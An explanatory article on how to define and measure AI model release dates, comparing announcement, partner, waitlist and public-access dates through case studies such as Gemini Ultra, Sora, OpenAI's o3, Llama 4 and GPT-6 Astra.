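# When Is an AI Model Released? Announcements, Partner Previews, Waitlists and Staged Rollouts

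## What counts as releasing an AI model?

OpenAI launched its AI model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but most users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, could not use the model that day. OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations first and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Releasing an AI model means letting people outside the company that built it use it. Much ordinary software is released on a single day, but the companies that build the most capable AI models tend to give access in steps over weeks or months, first to staff, then to a few chosen outsiders, then to larger groups of customers. People call nearly any of these steps a "release". On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opened with "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra". The launch notice, which the software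 developer Simon Willison quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said the model was "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations". Both statements are accurate, but anyone working out how long OpenAI's staff had Astra before everyone else did must first decide whether to count to launch day, 3 September, or to some later day.

### The usual order of steps

A launch that went through every common step would run like this:

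1. The developer's own staff use the model for research, programming and testing.
2. Outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.
3. Partners that the developer has chosen, often companies, try the model in their own work.
4. People on a waitlist get in, at whatever pace the developer sets.
5. Subscribers to paid plans get the model, sometimes the most expensive plan first.
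6. The developer declares general availability.
7. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines.

Some developers publish their own version of this list. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what developers disclose, counted seven. Google's version starts with internal testing, then moves to trusted testers outside the company, and then to a small portion of users, such as Gemini Ultra subscribers. Google may also add countries and languages in phases, and it requires further testing before a product reaches people under 18.

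A model may not go through every stage of release. A company may keep it in-house for its whole life, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as a legal problem. Other models reach only selected users. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe how Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and had no plan to make it generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

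Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted launch, as Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. A developer can also choose the opposite order, publishing the weights on the first day and building a paid service later.

Release steps can also run at the same time. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a separate track for advanced cybersecurity work. This track would open to a small group of alpha testers and then widen through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A customer could therefore have access to Astra for office work while still waiting to use it for advanced cybersecurity.

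### Dates and lags

Four dates mark the stages of a launch:

- The internal-use date is the day a developer's own staff can first use a model for their work.
- The announcement date is the day the developer first describes the model publicly, whether or not anyone outside can use it.
- The partner access date is the day the first chosen outside organisations or people can use the model.
- The public access date is the day anyone in at least one country can use the model at once, free or paid, without having to pass a selection.

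A costly subscription counts as public access under the last definition because anyone with the money can buy it, but a place on a waitlist does not. The announcement date can fall well before any access. OpenAI described Astra as an upcoming model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, 27 days before the launch.

The internal-use date is harder to pin down than it sounds because definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, this means internal deployment ends as soon as one outside tester logs in, even though staff continue to use the system as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the word "exclusively" and counts any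 model that a lab uses for privileged tasks, meaning those that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. The definitions differ mostly on when internal deployment ends, so the disagreement has limited effect on the start date.

Other complications do affect the start. OpenAI put in place an alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends and can block internal use. A model can therefore exist before staff may work with it. Delaney and colleagues give 24 February 2026 as the date for Mythos Preview inside Anthropic, but that date refers to an early version. It is a judgement call whether that version is "the same model" as the one partners received in April.

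Developers have their own labels for the later steps. "General availability" means full, supported access without an application, though its meaning varies by company. In a "limited preview", only selected users have access before a wider launch. The word "preview" alone doesn't show whether access is limited. Mythos Preview went only to chosen partners, whereas *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dates from 19 February 2026, as a current public offering that still had "preview" in its name at the end of September.

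A few more terms recur in launch notices. A trusted tester is an outside person or organisation the developer picks to use a model early. A waitlist is a queue that anyone may join, but the developer admits users at its own pace. A staged rollout reaches groups of users one after another, by plan, product feature or country. The API (application programming interface) lets other developers' programs call a model, and it often opens on a different day from the chatbot. A system card is the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

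With the dates in place, the delay is a subtraction:

**release lag = chosen release date − chosen starting date**

Writers usually count from the date internal use began, but sometimes from another event, such as the day outside evaluators got access. The result can be negative if a company announces a model before its own staff can use it.

In an invented example, a company's staff begin using a model called Heron on day 0, and outside evaluators begin on day 20. Chosen partners get it on day 30, the company announces it on day 40, anyone can buy access from day 60, and it becomes generally available on day 100.

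| Chosen release date | Lag from internal use | Lag from evaluators' first access |
|---|---|---|
| Partner access | 30 days | 10 days |
| Announcement | 40 days | 20 days |
| Public access | 60 days | 40 days |
| General availability | 100 days | 80 days |

The first column of figures gives four lags for a single launch, all correct, and the longest is more than three times the shortest. The second column shows how much the starting date also matters. "Heron came out after 40 days" could mean that the company announced it 40 days after staff began using it, or that the public got it 40 days after the evaluators did.

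### Release options and access

Staged release goes back to 2019, when OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. OpenAI explained the decision in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

Four years later Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, arranged a developer's release options along a gradient with six levels. The first is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use, and the second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, where people type into a model that runs on the developer's servers. The fourth is API access, which lets outsiders build on the model and study it more closely while the developer can still track what they do. At the fifth level people can download the model itself, though the developer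 may withhold components such as the training data, and at the sixth every component is available. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control.

Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a decision separate from these levels. A developer can gate a hosted model or a downloadable one, but gating works badly for downloads because recipients can share the files.

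An announcement alone does not count as a release on the gradient, which classes Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed although the public knew about them. The gradient is less useful for dating releases. Solaiman placed each system by its original method of release, so GPT-2 remains under "staged" even though anyone can now download it. Staged release also differs from the neighbouring categories because the model moves through several levels of access, each with its own date, whereas a model can stay at hosted access indefinitely. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 moved from hosted access to the API after seven months, and a record with room for only one release date cannot include both.

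*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access. Release concerns whether a component of a system is available. Access covers what people need in order to use it: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (for instance, an interface that a non-programmer can handle) and utility (such as whether the model works in the user's language). For example, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are open, but running the model locally takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. The model therefore did not become usable for a small research group on the day Meta published the weights.

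*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses the same point mathematically. Its model of release policy includes a delay between the publication of weights and effective use, which may differ from one group to another. Strictly, then, each kind of user has its own release date. The four dates above are a compromise because they record when a developer made a model available, but not how many people had the means to use it.

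### Why developers release in steps

Safety testing is the reason developers give most prominently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that threshold and disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections.

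A related argument is that if the people who maintain important software get a powerful model early, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. In the calibration reported by *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study, the frequency of attacks is 0.34 under a public release and 0.26 when only the defender gets the new model and the attacker is one generation behind.

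That benefit depends on speed. Commey writes the condition as T_P < min(T_S, τ), where T_P is the time the chosen defenders need to put protections in place, T_S is the time well-equipped attackers need to get a comparable model some other way, and τ is the date of public release. If the defenders miss either deadline, they get no exclusive head start. Restriction also holds back every defender the developer did not choose. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, so withholding the model delays those defenders longer than it delays the attackers. Commey adds that release can still be worse once casual misuse and irreversible harm are counted.

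Starting with a small group of users also lets developers get feedback while mistakes affect few people. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at launch and planned to adjust them over time. Google's policy, as quoted in the transparency index, is to keep testing whether its safeguards work as intended before it expands access.

Computing capacity also limits how widely a company can release a model. A company that hosts its own model needs graphics processors to handle every request, and Solaiman and colleagues point to a worldwide shortage of them. Admitting users by waitlist or by plan keeps demand within what the company can serve.

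Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to describe how they review their safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

Giving partners early access also helps with publicity, because those customers can vouch for the product as soon as it launches. The design company Canva had access to Astra before the launch. The day after the launch, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted Canva's head of AI products praising the model.

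The commercial reasons for holding a model back may be growing. A model that speeds up AI research is valuable to the company that has it, and selling access would help competitors too. Competitors could also copy some of its ability by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on its outputs. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant thought companies would keep the full model and sell smaller ones distilled from it. These are the expectations of a small sample, and other interviewees pointed to pressures to release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

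### Why the lag matters

Outsiders cannot test a model that only a company's staff can use, and the International AI Safety Report, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote, acknowledges that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". The lag between internal use and public release is one of the few clues to how advanced a company's internal systems are. If staff typically have a model for three months before the public does, those systems are probably about three months ahead of anything an outside researcher, a regulator or a rival can examine. The estimate matters most when companies use their newest models to build the next ones, because the public would then learn of any acceleration late.

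It is easy to misjudge how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues write that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch and that the internal-only period has since shortened, citing the three weeks of outside safety testing before GPT-5. They add in a footnote that the three weeks cover only the time that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5, and that OpenAI may have tested it internally for longer. Because the GPT-4 figure counts from use by OpenAI's staff and the GPT-5 figure counts from METR's access, some of the apparent shortening, possibly all of it, could come from the change of starting date.

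## What release date does an announcement without access give?

An announcement without access gives no release date, because a model has none until somebody outside the company can use it. Some catalogues still record the announcement date as the release date, even though the two can be months apart.

The size of the error can be worked out even if the company keeps its internal-use date secret. Suppose staff began using a model on day *s*, the company announced it on day *a*, and the public got it on day *p*. The lag to the announcement is *a* − *s* and the lag to public access is *p* − *s*. The difference between them is *p* − *a*, and *s* drops out. For three well-known launches it comes to this:

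| Model | Announced | Anyone could buy access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 | 64 days |
| OpenAI's Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days |
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |

### Gemini Ultra

Google announced its Gemini family in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use, and Ultra, the largest. Most of the benchmark results in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) were for Ultra. It beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks and was the first model to outscore human experts on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with a score of 90.0%. That day, people could use Pro through Google's chatbot Bard in more than 170 countries and territories, and Nano on the Pixel 8 Pro phone, but Google promised Ultra for "early next year".

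"Google released Gemini on 6 December 2023" is true of Pro and Nano but not of Ultra, the model with the record scores. People who tried Gemini that month used a weaker model, and Tech Brew (2023) reported complaints that it got basic facts wrong. ITPro's *Now you can try out Google Gemini Pro for yourself* noted that Google was comparing Ultra, which nobody could buy, with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been out since March.

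Google next gave Ultra to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts, but it is unclear when they first had access. On 13 December SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that a select number of users already had Ultra on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business developers. But Google Cloud wrote in a post the same day, "We will be making Gemini Ultra available to select customers". These two accounts establish only that selected access began between the announcement and the public launch.

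The public got access to Gemini Ultra on 8 February 2024, when Google launched Gemini Advanced, a subscription that included the model and cost $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). Google offered the subscription in more than 150 countries and territories, in English only.

Developers who wanted to build on Ultra through the API had to wait longer. On 15 February, 71 days after the announcement, Google declared the model "generally available" on Vertex AI "via allowlist", so only approved customers could use it. OODA Loop's *Google makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024) remarked that general availability doesn't usually work that way. In *How can I get access to Gemini Ultra in Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, zer0Tokens asked whether a startup could get the model at all, since a sales representative had mentioned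 only "Select Developers" and enterprises. The reply was that approvals were at Google's discretion. By the definitions used here, this was still partner access. A startup without approval could truthfully say that Ultra wasn't out, even though subscribers could chat with it that week.

Also on 15 February, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a smaller model that Google said performed at Ultra's level, and put it into private preview. Some developers were still waiting for approval to use Ultra when Google announced this replacement.

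Reference works disagree about when Google released Gemini Ultra. LLM Reference, a catalogue of models, gives 13 December 2023, the day Google opened Gemini Pro to developers. Find AI List gives February 2024.

### Sora

OpenAI showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. It then gave access to some artists and to red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults. In November a group of artists with early access leaked Sora. The leak doesn't count as public access, because OpenAI had not yet opened Sora to everyone.

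OpenAI opened Sora to subscribers on two ChatGPT plans on 9 December 2024 (*Sora is here*, 2024). The plans cost $20 and $200 a month, according to Willison (2024), and subscribers on the cheaper one could make up to 50 videos a month at low resolution. OpenAI excluded business and education accounts and anyone under 18, and most of Europe would get access later. A few people had access shortly before the public. The video reviewer Marques Brownlee wrote on launch day that he had been using Sora for about a week, in a post reproduced in Neurohive's *Sora Turbo*.

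Crouse (2024) reported in *OpenAI's Sora* that OpenAI spent part of the 298 days building a faster version and working out how to release a video generator responsibly. Cost was probably also a factor, since at launch OpenAI was still trying to make the technology affordable for everyone. It also limited uploads of real people's likenesses to a small group of testers while it improved its protections against deepfakes.

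OpenAI has added a notice to Sora's launch page that the product is unavailable as of 26 April 2026, about 500 days after the public first got access. Customers had waited more than half that long for access after it was announced.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI showed results from o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and then put a version of it inside another product. It later cancelled o3, but then released it after all.

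| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could use o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Showed test results | Testers OpenAI had invited; safety researchers could apply |
| 2 February 2025 | Launched deep research, a tool that writes reports from web sources | Subscribers to the Pro plan, but only a specialised version inside that tool |
| 12 February 2025 | Cancelled o3 as a separate model | No change |
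| 4 April 2025 | Reversed the cancellation | Plus subscribers too, since 25 February, but still only inside deep research |
| 16 April 2025 | Released o3 | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, and developers through the API |
| A week later | Planned to extend access | Enterprise and Edu customers |

Willison, who took notes during OpenAI's broadcast, recorded that o3 would be available for "public safety testing" starting that day, but the first step was only to open an application form. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, the form asked for a research focus and past publications and warned that o3 would not be ready for several weeks, even for the people selected. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed use for safety research only and let OpenAI cut off access. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, according to OpenAI's *Early access for safety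 testing*.

A stronger candidate for an earlier release date is 2 February. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) described the tool as running on a version of "the upcoming OpenAI o3 model", tuned for browsing and data analysis. If that counts as releasing o3, the public had it after 44 days instead of 117. It shouldn't count, because subscribers could not use this version for whatever they liked, and OpenAI was still calling o3 "upcoming". But February is a better answer than April if the question is when the public first benefited from o3's abilities.

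Ten days later, o3 seemed to have no release date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company would fold o3 into GPT-5 and "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model". Futurism's *Hasty Reversal* noted that OpenAI executives had been talking about a launch in February or March. On 4 April, in a post also reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman announced a change of plans, and o3 came out 12 days later. Someone compiling a list of models in March 2025 could reasonably have recorded o3 as announced and abandoned.

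OpenAI (2025) added o3 to the ChatGPT model menu for paying subscribers on 16 April. Some developers had to verify their organisations before using it through the API, and free users got only the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, on 26 August 2026 according to the schedule in its *Model Release Notes*.

### When the released model is not the announced one

All three subtractions assume that the company sold the same model it had announced. That is false for o3, and the evidence is unusually good because the same outside group tested both the announced version and the one sold.

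The nonprofit ARC Prize maintains ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Before the December announcement, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3 on 100 puzzles that it does not make public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computing.

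ARC Prize tested the public model in April, and it did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it had released a different model, and the write-up lists what had changed:

- The production o3 was a different model from the one tested in December.
- It could take images as input, while the December version handled only text.
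- It did not have access to as much computing when answering.
- OpenAI had trained the December version on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the public version on them directly.
- OpenAI had tuned the public version for chat and product use.

The drop from 76% to 41% overstates how much the model changed. ARC Prize's "low" setting in December meant six attempts per puzzle, while "low" in April controlled how long the public model reasoned, so the two scores reflect different levels of effort as well as different models. The 53% also counts seven unanswered puzzles as wrong. At the high setting, the public o3 answered 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier.

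When OpenAI announced o3, its posts described the results as coming from "an early version", as reproduced in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024), and its own page labelled the event "o3 preview". Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift* (2025) quotes Altman as saying in April that the company had been able to "really improve on what we previewed". His claim is compatible with ARC Prize's lower scores, because a model can become more useful to customers and learn to read images while doing worse on puzzles that reward enormous amounts of computing.

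The 117 days therefore run from the demonstration of one system to the sale of another. The December system never went on general sale, so it has no public release date. The 117 days also do not show that OpenAI's staff had the released model four months before customers did, because OpenAI may have finished that version only shortly before 16 April. The public got access to December's level of performance later than 16 April, if at all, because ARC Prize's April write-up called o3 at the medium setting, which scored 53%, the strongest publicly available model it had tested.

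Sora has the same problem in a milder form. The product that went on sale was Sora Turbo, which OpenAI called a new version, "significantly faster" than the one it had previewed in February, so the 298 days include the time it took to build Turbo. Gemini Ultra kept its name throughout, but when Google announced it, the company was still fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) and training it on people's ratings of its answers. Hsiao confirmed that this work went ahead before the launch. The December scores therefore come from an earlier state of the model than the one subscribers got.

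How much change makes a different model is a matter of judgement, as with the early version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff used. Finishing work of the kind Google described is normal, and treating Ultra as two models would be pedantic. If the developer says the model has changed, as OpenAI did with o3, that is a good reason to keep two entries. In either case, a careful record gives the version with each date, as in "o3-preview, shown 20 December 2024; o3, released 16 April 2025".

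Even when a company announces and releases a model on the same day, it may advertise a score from a version that nobody can download. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between chatbots' answers. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The Decoder reported that Meta had specially tuned the version it submitted and that the public got a different one. Codersera's *Why Llama 4 is a disaster* reports that the experimental version briefly ranked second and that the ordinary one came in at about 32nd once people tested it.

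### Models announced and never released

In the same announcement, Meta previewed a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. It said Behemoth was still training but already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta never publicly committed to a release date. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had delayed the launch first to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

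The Journal's sources also said that people inside Meta worried Behemoth would not perform as well as the company had publicly claimed. Analytics India Magazine repeated that account and reported that the model's teams stopped testing it after Meta set up its superintelligence lab in mid-2025. Lockwood, a technical commentator, writes in the notes *Llama 4* that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly. In April 2026, a year after the preview, Codersera found that the model was still unreleased and had no public timetable. None of these reports amounts to an announcement by Meta that it had cancelled the model.

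In April 2026, a fairer entry for Behemoth is "announced, unreleased after one year", which statisticians can use as a minimum waiting time. Using the announcement date, 5 April 2025, as the release date would make Meta appear to have quickly released a model that nobody outside the company received. Leaving out models like this would also distort the record, because it would remove the longest waits. The entry has to stay open to revision, since even a cancelled model can still be released, as o3 was after seven weeks of official cancellation.

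OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model is harder to track than Behemoth, which would be recognisable if Meta published it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, solving five of the six. The company presented this as a research result and did not expect to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for many months. The model had no product name, so its present status is unclear. A later OpenAI product might contain it, descend from it or merely use some of the same training methods, and customers could not tell which. Good olympiad results from a later public model would show that the public had access to the capability, but they would not give a release date for the July model.

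### What an announcement is evidence of

The best reason to give weight to announcement dates is that people can act on the news that something is possible before they can use it. In December, ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on its puzzles, after models from OpenAI's GPT series had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating, published its guesses about how o3 worked, and called for an open-source replication. None of that required public access. A researcher who waited for the April release would have learned about the jump almost four months late, and from a model that scored 53%.

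For a history of what AI could do, 20 December is the better date for o3 because an outside group, ARC Prize, tested it on puzzles the group had kept out of public view. But OpenAI still decided much of what ARC Prize could find out. ARC Prize tested o3 at the two levels of computing that OpenAI specified. It had no version without the benchmark-specific training, so it couldn't work out how much of the score came from that training. It also had no price for o3, so it estimated the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models. Its current estimate for the run that scored 87.5% is $456,000, or about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle it had paid people.

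Most announcements come with less support than that. Meta based its claims for Behemoth on its own tests of an unfinished model, and nobody outside the company could run the model to check them. Ordinary users had to wait 64 days before they could check the scores Google published for Ultra. Selected testers can check a model earlier, but the company chooses them and may limit what they do with it, as OpenAI did in its terms for safety researchers.

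Public access lets people try their own prompts. On the first day of public access to Sora, Willison requested a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path and got a video in which the bird switched direction halfway through. For the previous 298 days, only people with early access could have tried that prompt. One clip proves little about Sora's overall quality, and Willison didn't think the fault significant.

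A company can sometimes publish enough for outsiders to check part of a claim without using the model. OpenAI posted its olympiad model's proofs, which mathematicians can check without knowing what produced them. Outsiders can't tell from the proofs how much computing they took, how many attempts the model made or whether it would do as well on next year's problems. The proofs are good evidence that OpenAI had a system capable of writing them in July 2025, but they don't indicate when anyone else would be able to use such a system.

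## When is a model out if access spreads by waitlist, price, feature and country?

A model is out for a given person on the day it works in their account. In a staged rollout, people get access on different days, so any single release date will be wrong for most of them. The public access date is a sensible default, but it can fall months after the first outside users got access and months before a customer in another country did.

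### Waitlists

Google's chatbot Bard went through most of the possible release steps in a little over five months. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and gave it to trusted testers. On 21 March, 43 days later, it opened a waitlist for people in the United States and the United Kingdom. It dropped the waitlist on 10 May, 93 days after the announcement, and offered Bard in about 180 countries and territories. People in the European Union got it on 13 July, 157 days after the announcement.

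The public access date is 10 May, when people no longer had to join a waitlist to use Bard. There is a reasonable case for 21 March, since ordinary people could first sign up that day and some got in quickly, but signing up did not guarantee immediate access. Google did not publish how many people it let in each day, so the dates show only that anyone in those two countries who joined on 21 March waited no more than 50 days.

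Google also changed the model behind Bard during those months, replacing a small version of its language model LaMDA with the newer PaLM 2 by 10 May. Europeans therefore never had the Bard that the testers tried in February. The 157 days measure how long they waited for a product called Bard, but are a poor measure of their wait for any particular model.

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI made GPT-4 available in its chatbot to anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, but developers who wanted to build on it through the API had to join a waitlist. OpenAI said it would invite more developers gradually to balance capacity with demand. It declared the GPT-4 API generally available on 6 July, 114 days later.

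Even then, OpenAI opened the API only to existing developers with a record of successful payments, and planned to admit new ones by the end of the month. Programmers who had never paid OpenAI could not yet call the GPT-4 API, although it had been announced as generally available. The public access date is 14 March for the model, but probably some day in late July for the API alone.

In a queue, a company admits people in order, whoever they are. If it admits *r* people a day, the person in place *n* waits about *n/r* days, so number 2,000,000 gets in after 20 days at a rate of 100,000 a day. If the company instead selects whom to admit, the wait can't be calculated this way, because someone the company doesn't want may never get in. The startup that asked Google about Gemini Ultra on Vertex AI was in that position.

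Real waitlists don't fit the formula exactly. OpenAI gave priority for the GPT-4 API to developers who contributed useful tests of its models, so the queue was partly selective. A company can also slow a queue down, or let in people from one industry first, without telling anyone. In practice, a waitlist is a queue if anyone who meets the published conditions will eventually get access without doing anything else. The day it closes is then a good upper limit on everyone's wait. Otherwise, the early users are closer to chosen partners, even if they joined through a sign-up page.

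### Price: GPT-6 Astra, day by day

OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-6 Astra based on what they paid and which programme they belonged to, with no public waitlist. The rollout is unusually well documented because so many paying customers complained about it.

| Date in California, 2026 | Who gained access to Astra |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | OpenAI's staff |
| 3 September | Selected organisations in the Daybreak Access programme |
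| 4 September, around midday | Subscribers to the Pro plans ($100 and $200 a month) and business customers |
| 4 September, by early evening | Plus subscribers ($20 a month) and all Business customers, in two parts of ChatGPT only |
| 3 to 7 September | Developers using OpenAI's API (sources differ on the day) |
| 8 September | Customers of Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock |
| 30 October | Still no access for free users |

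The launch-day entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) reads, "Astra is not yet generally available." In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), Ruberry likewise called the launch the start of a phased release, limited at first to businesses.

Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, got access first. This upset Pro subscribers, who pay the most and were used to getting new models on the first day. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, they filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts with complaints. Altman apologised and said he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend, but would not promise it.

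Pro and Business customers began to get Astra on Friday 4 September, before Plus customers, Hall (2026) reported in an update to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* around midday in California. Plus accounts followed within hours, according to Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus'a geliyor*. Hall did not distinguish between the standard and Premium Business plans. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) described a later step that included all Plus and Business users, so standard Business customers probably got access at the same time as Plus.

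That Chinese report appeared on the morning of 5 September in Beijing, when it was still the afternoon of 4 September in California. The difference in dates is trivial when a delay lasts months. But for Astra, somebody who took the launch date from an American page and the Plus date from a Chinese one would calculate a delay of two days instead of one.

The API release is harder to date. Axios reported on 3 September that API developers would get Astra in the coming days, but OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a record of changes to the API, dates the release to 3 September. Free Press Journal reported that Astra was in the API by 7 September. All three accounts would be consistent if a few chosen developers could call the model on launch day and the rest had to wait. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, was integrating Astra into its product on launch day, according to a customer's comment that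 OpenAI published the following week. A changelog entry may therefore mark the day OpenAI switched a model on, even if some developers could not use it until later.

AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced general availability on 8 September, five days after the launch. A company that buys all its AI through Amazon could reasonably treat 8 September as the release date.

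Free users are the largest group left out. On 8 October, 35 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI began giving them GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, under the name GPT-6. Plus subscribers had got GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chat the day before. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October list no release of Astra to free users. By mid-October it was roughly true that everyone had GPT-6, but only if the name included models other than Astra.

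An eligible plan did not guarantee immediate access. OpenAI turned Astra off by default for Enterprise customers, so employees had to wait for an administrator to enable it. A subscription also provides public access only if new customers can buy it. OpenAI announced on 29 September that the $200 Pro plan was "available for new subscriptions again", so newcomers had been unable to buy it for some period before then. This does not affect Astra's public access date, because Plus subscribers got the model on the same day as Pro subscribers.

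By the definitions used here, Astra's partner access date is no later than 3 September and its public access date is 4 September. The one-day difference angered customers, but it hardly changes the lag from internal use, because staff had the model "weeks before launch", in OpenAI's words.

OpenAI offered to compensate every paying ChatGPT user for the delay with one usage reset, which restores a used-up allowance, for each day they went without Astra. The count starts on 4 September according to 凤凰网, but on 3 September according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*.

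Besides Astra's cybersecurity risk, Notebookcheck reports computing capacity as a reason for the staging, citing a spokesperson who described Astra as a very large model. Safety can explain why vetted defenders went first. But Pro subscribers, who pay $100, also got Astra a few hours before Plus subscribers, who pay $20. Since paying more does not make a user less of a risk, capacity and the wish to reward expensive plans are likelier reasons for that gap.

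### Features under one name

After 4 September, Plus subscribers could use Astra in two of ChatGPT's three parts, Work (for longer jobs that the model carries out by itself) and Codex (for programming), but not in Chat (for conversation). In Chat, OpenAI offered Astra under the name GPT-6 Pro, and only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. According to Notebookcheck, the $100 plan allowed 50 messages a week in Chat and the $200 plan allowed 200.

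OpenAI had promised Astra to "all" Plus users. In *Clarification Needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, participants debated whether it had kept that promise. The customer who opened the thread had Astra in Work but only older models in Codex, and argued that a natural reading of the promise included ordinary Chat, where long-term users keep years of conversations and projects. Another participant replied that OpenAI had released a model called GPT-6 Astra and had never announced a version for Chat. A third pointed out that OpenAI's help pages described the Chat option as powered by Astra, which makes it hard to argue that the two are unrelated.

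The thread also shows that access varied within a single plan. One Pro subscriber had Astra in the desktop app but not in the Chat mode of the Android app or the website. A customer in Canada had stopped paying until it was clear the model was live.

OpenAI's 4 September launch counts as a release of Astra to Plus subscribers, because they could give it general tasks in Work. In February 2025, by contrast, subscribers could use only a specialised version of o3, and only for writing research reports. Still, the complaint was fair about the wording, and a careful record would read "Plus, in Work and Codex, 4 September". Plus subscribers got GPT-6 in ordinary Chat on 7 October, but the model was Sol, while the Pro option continued to use Astra.

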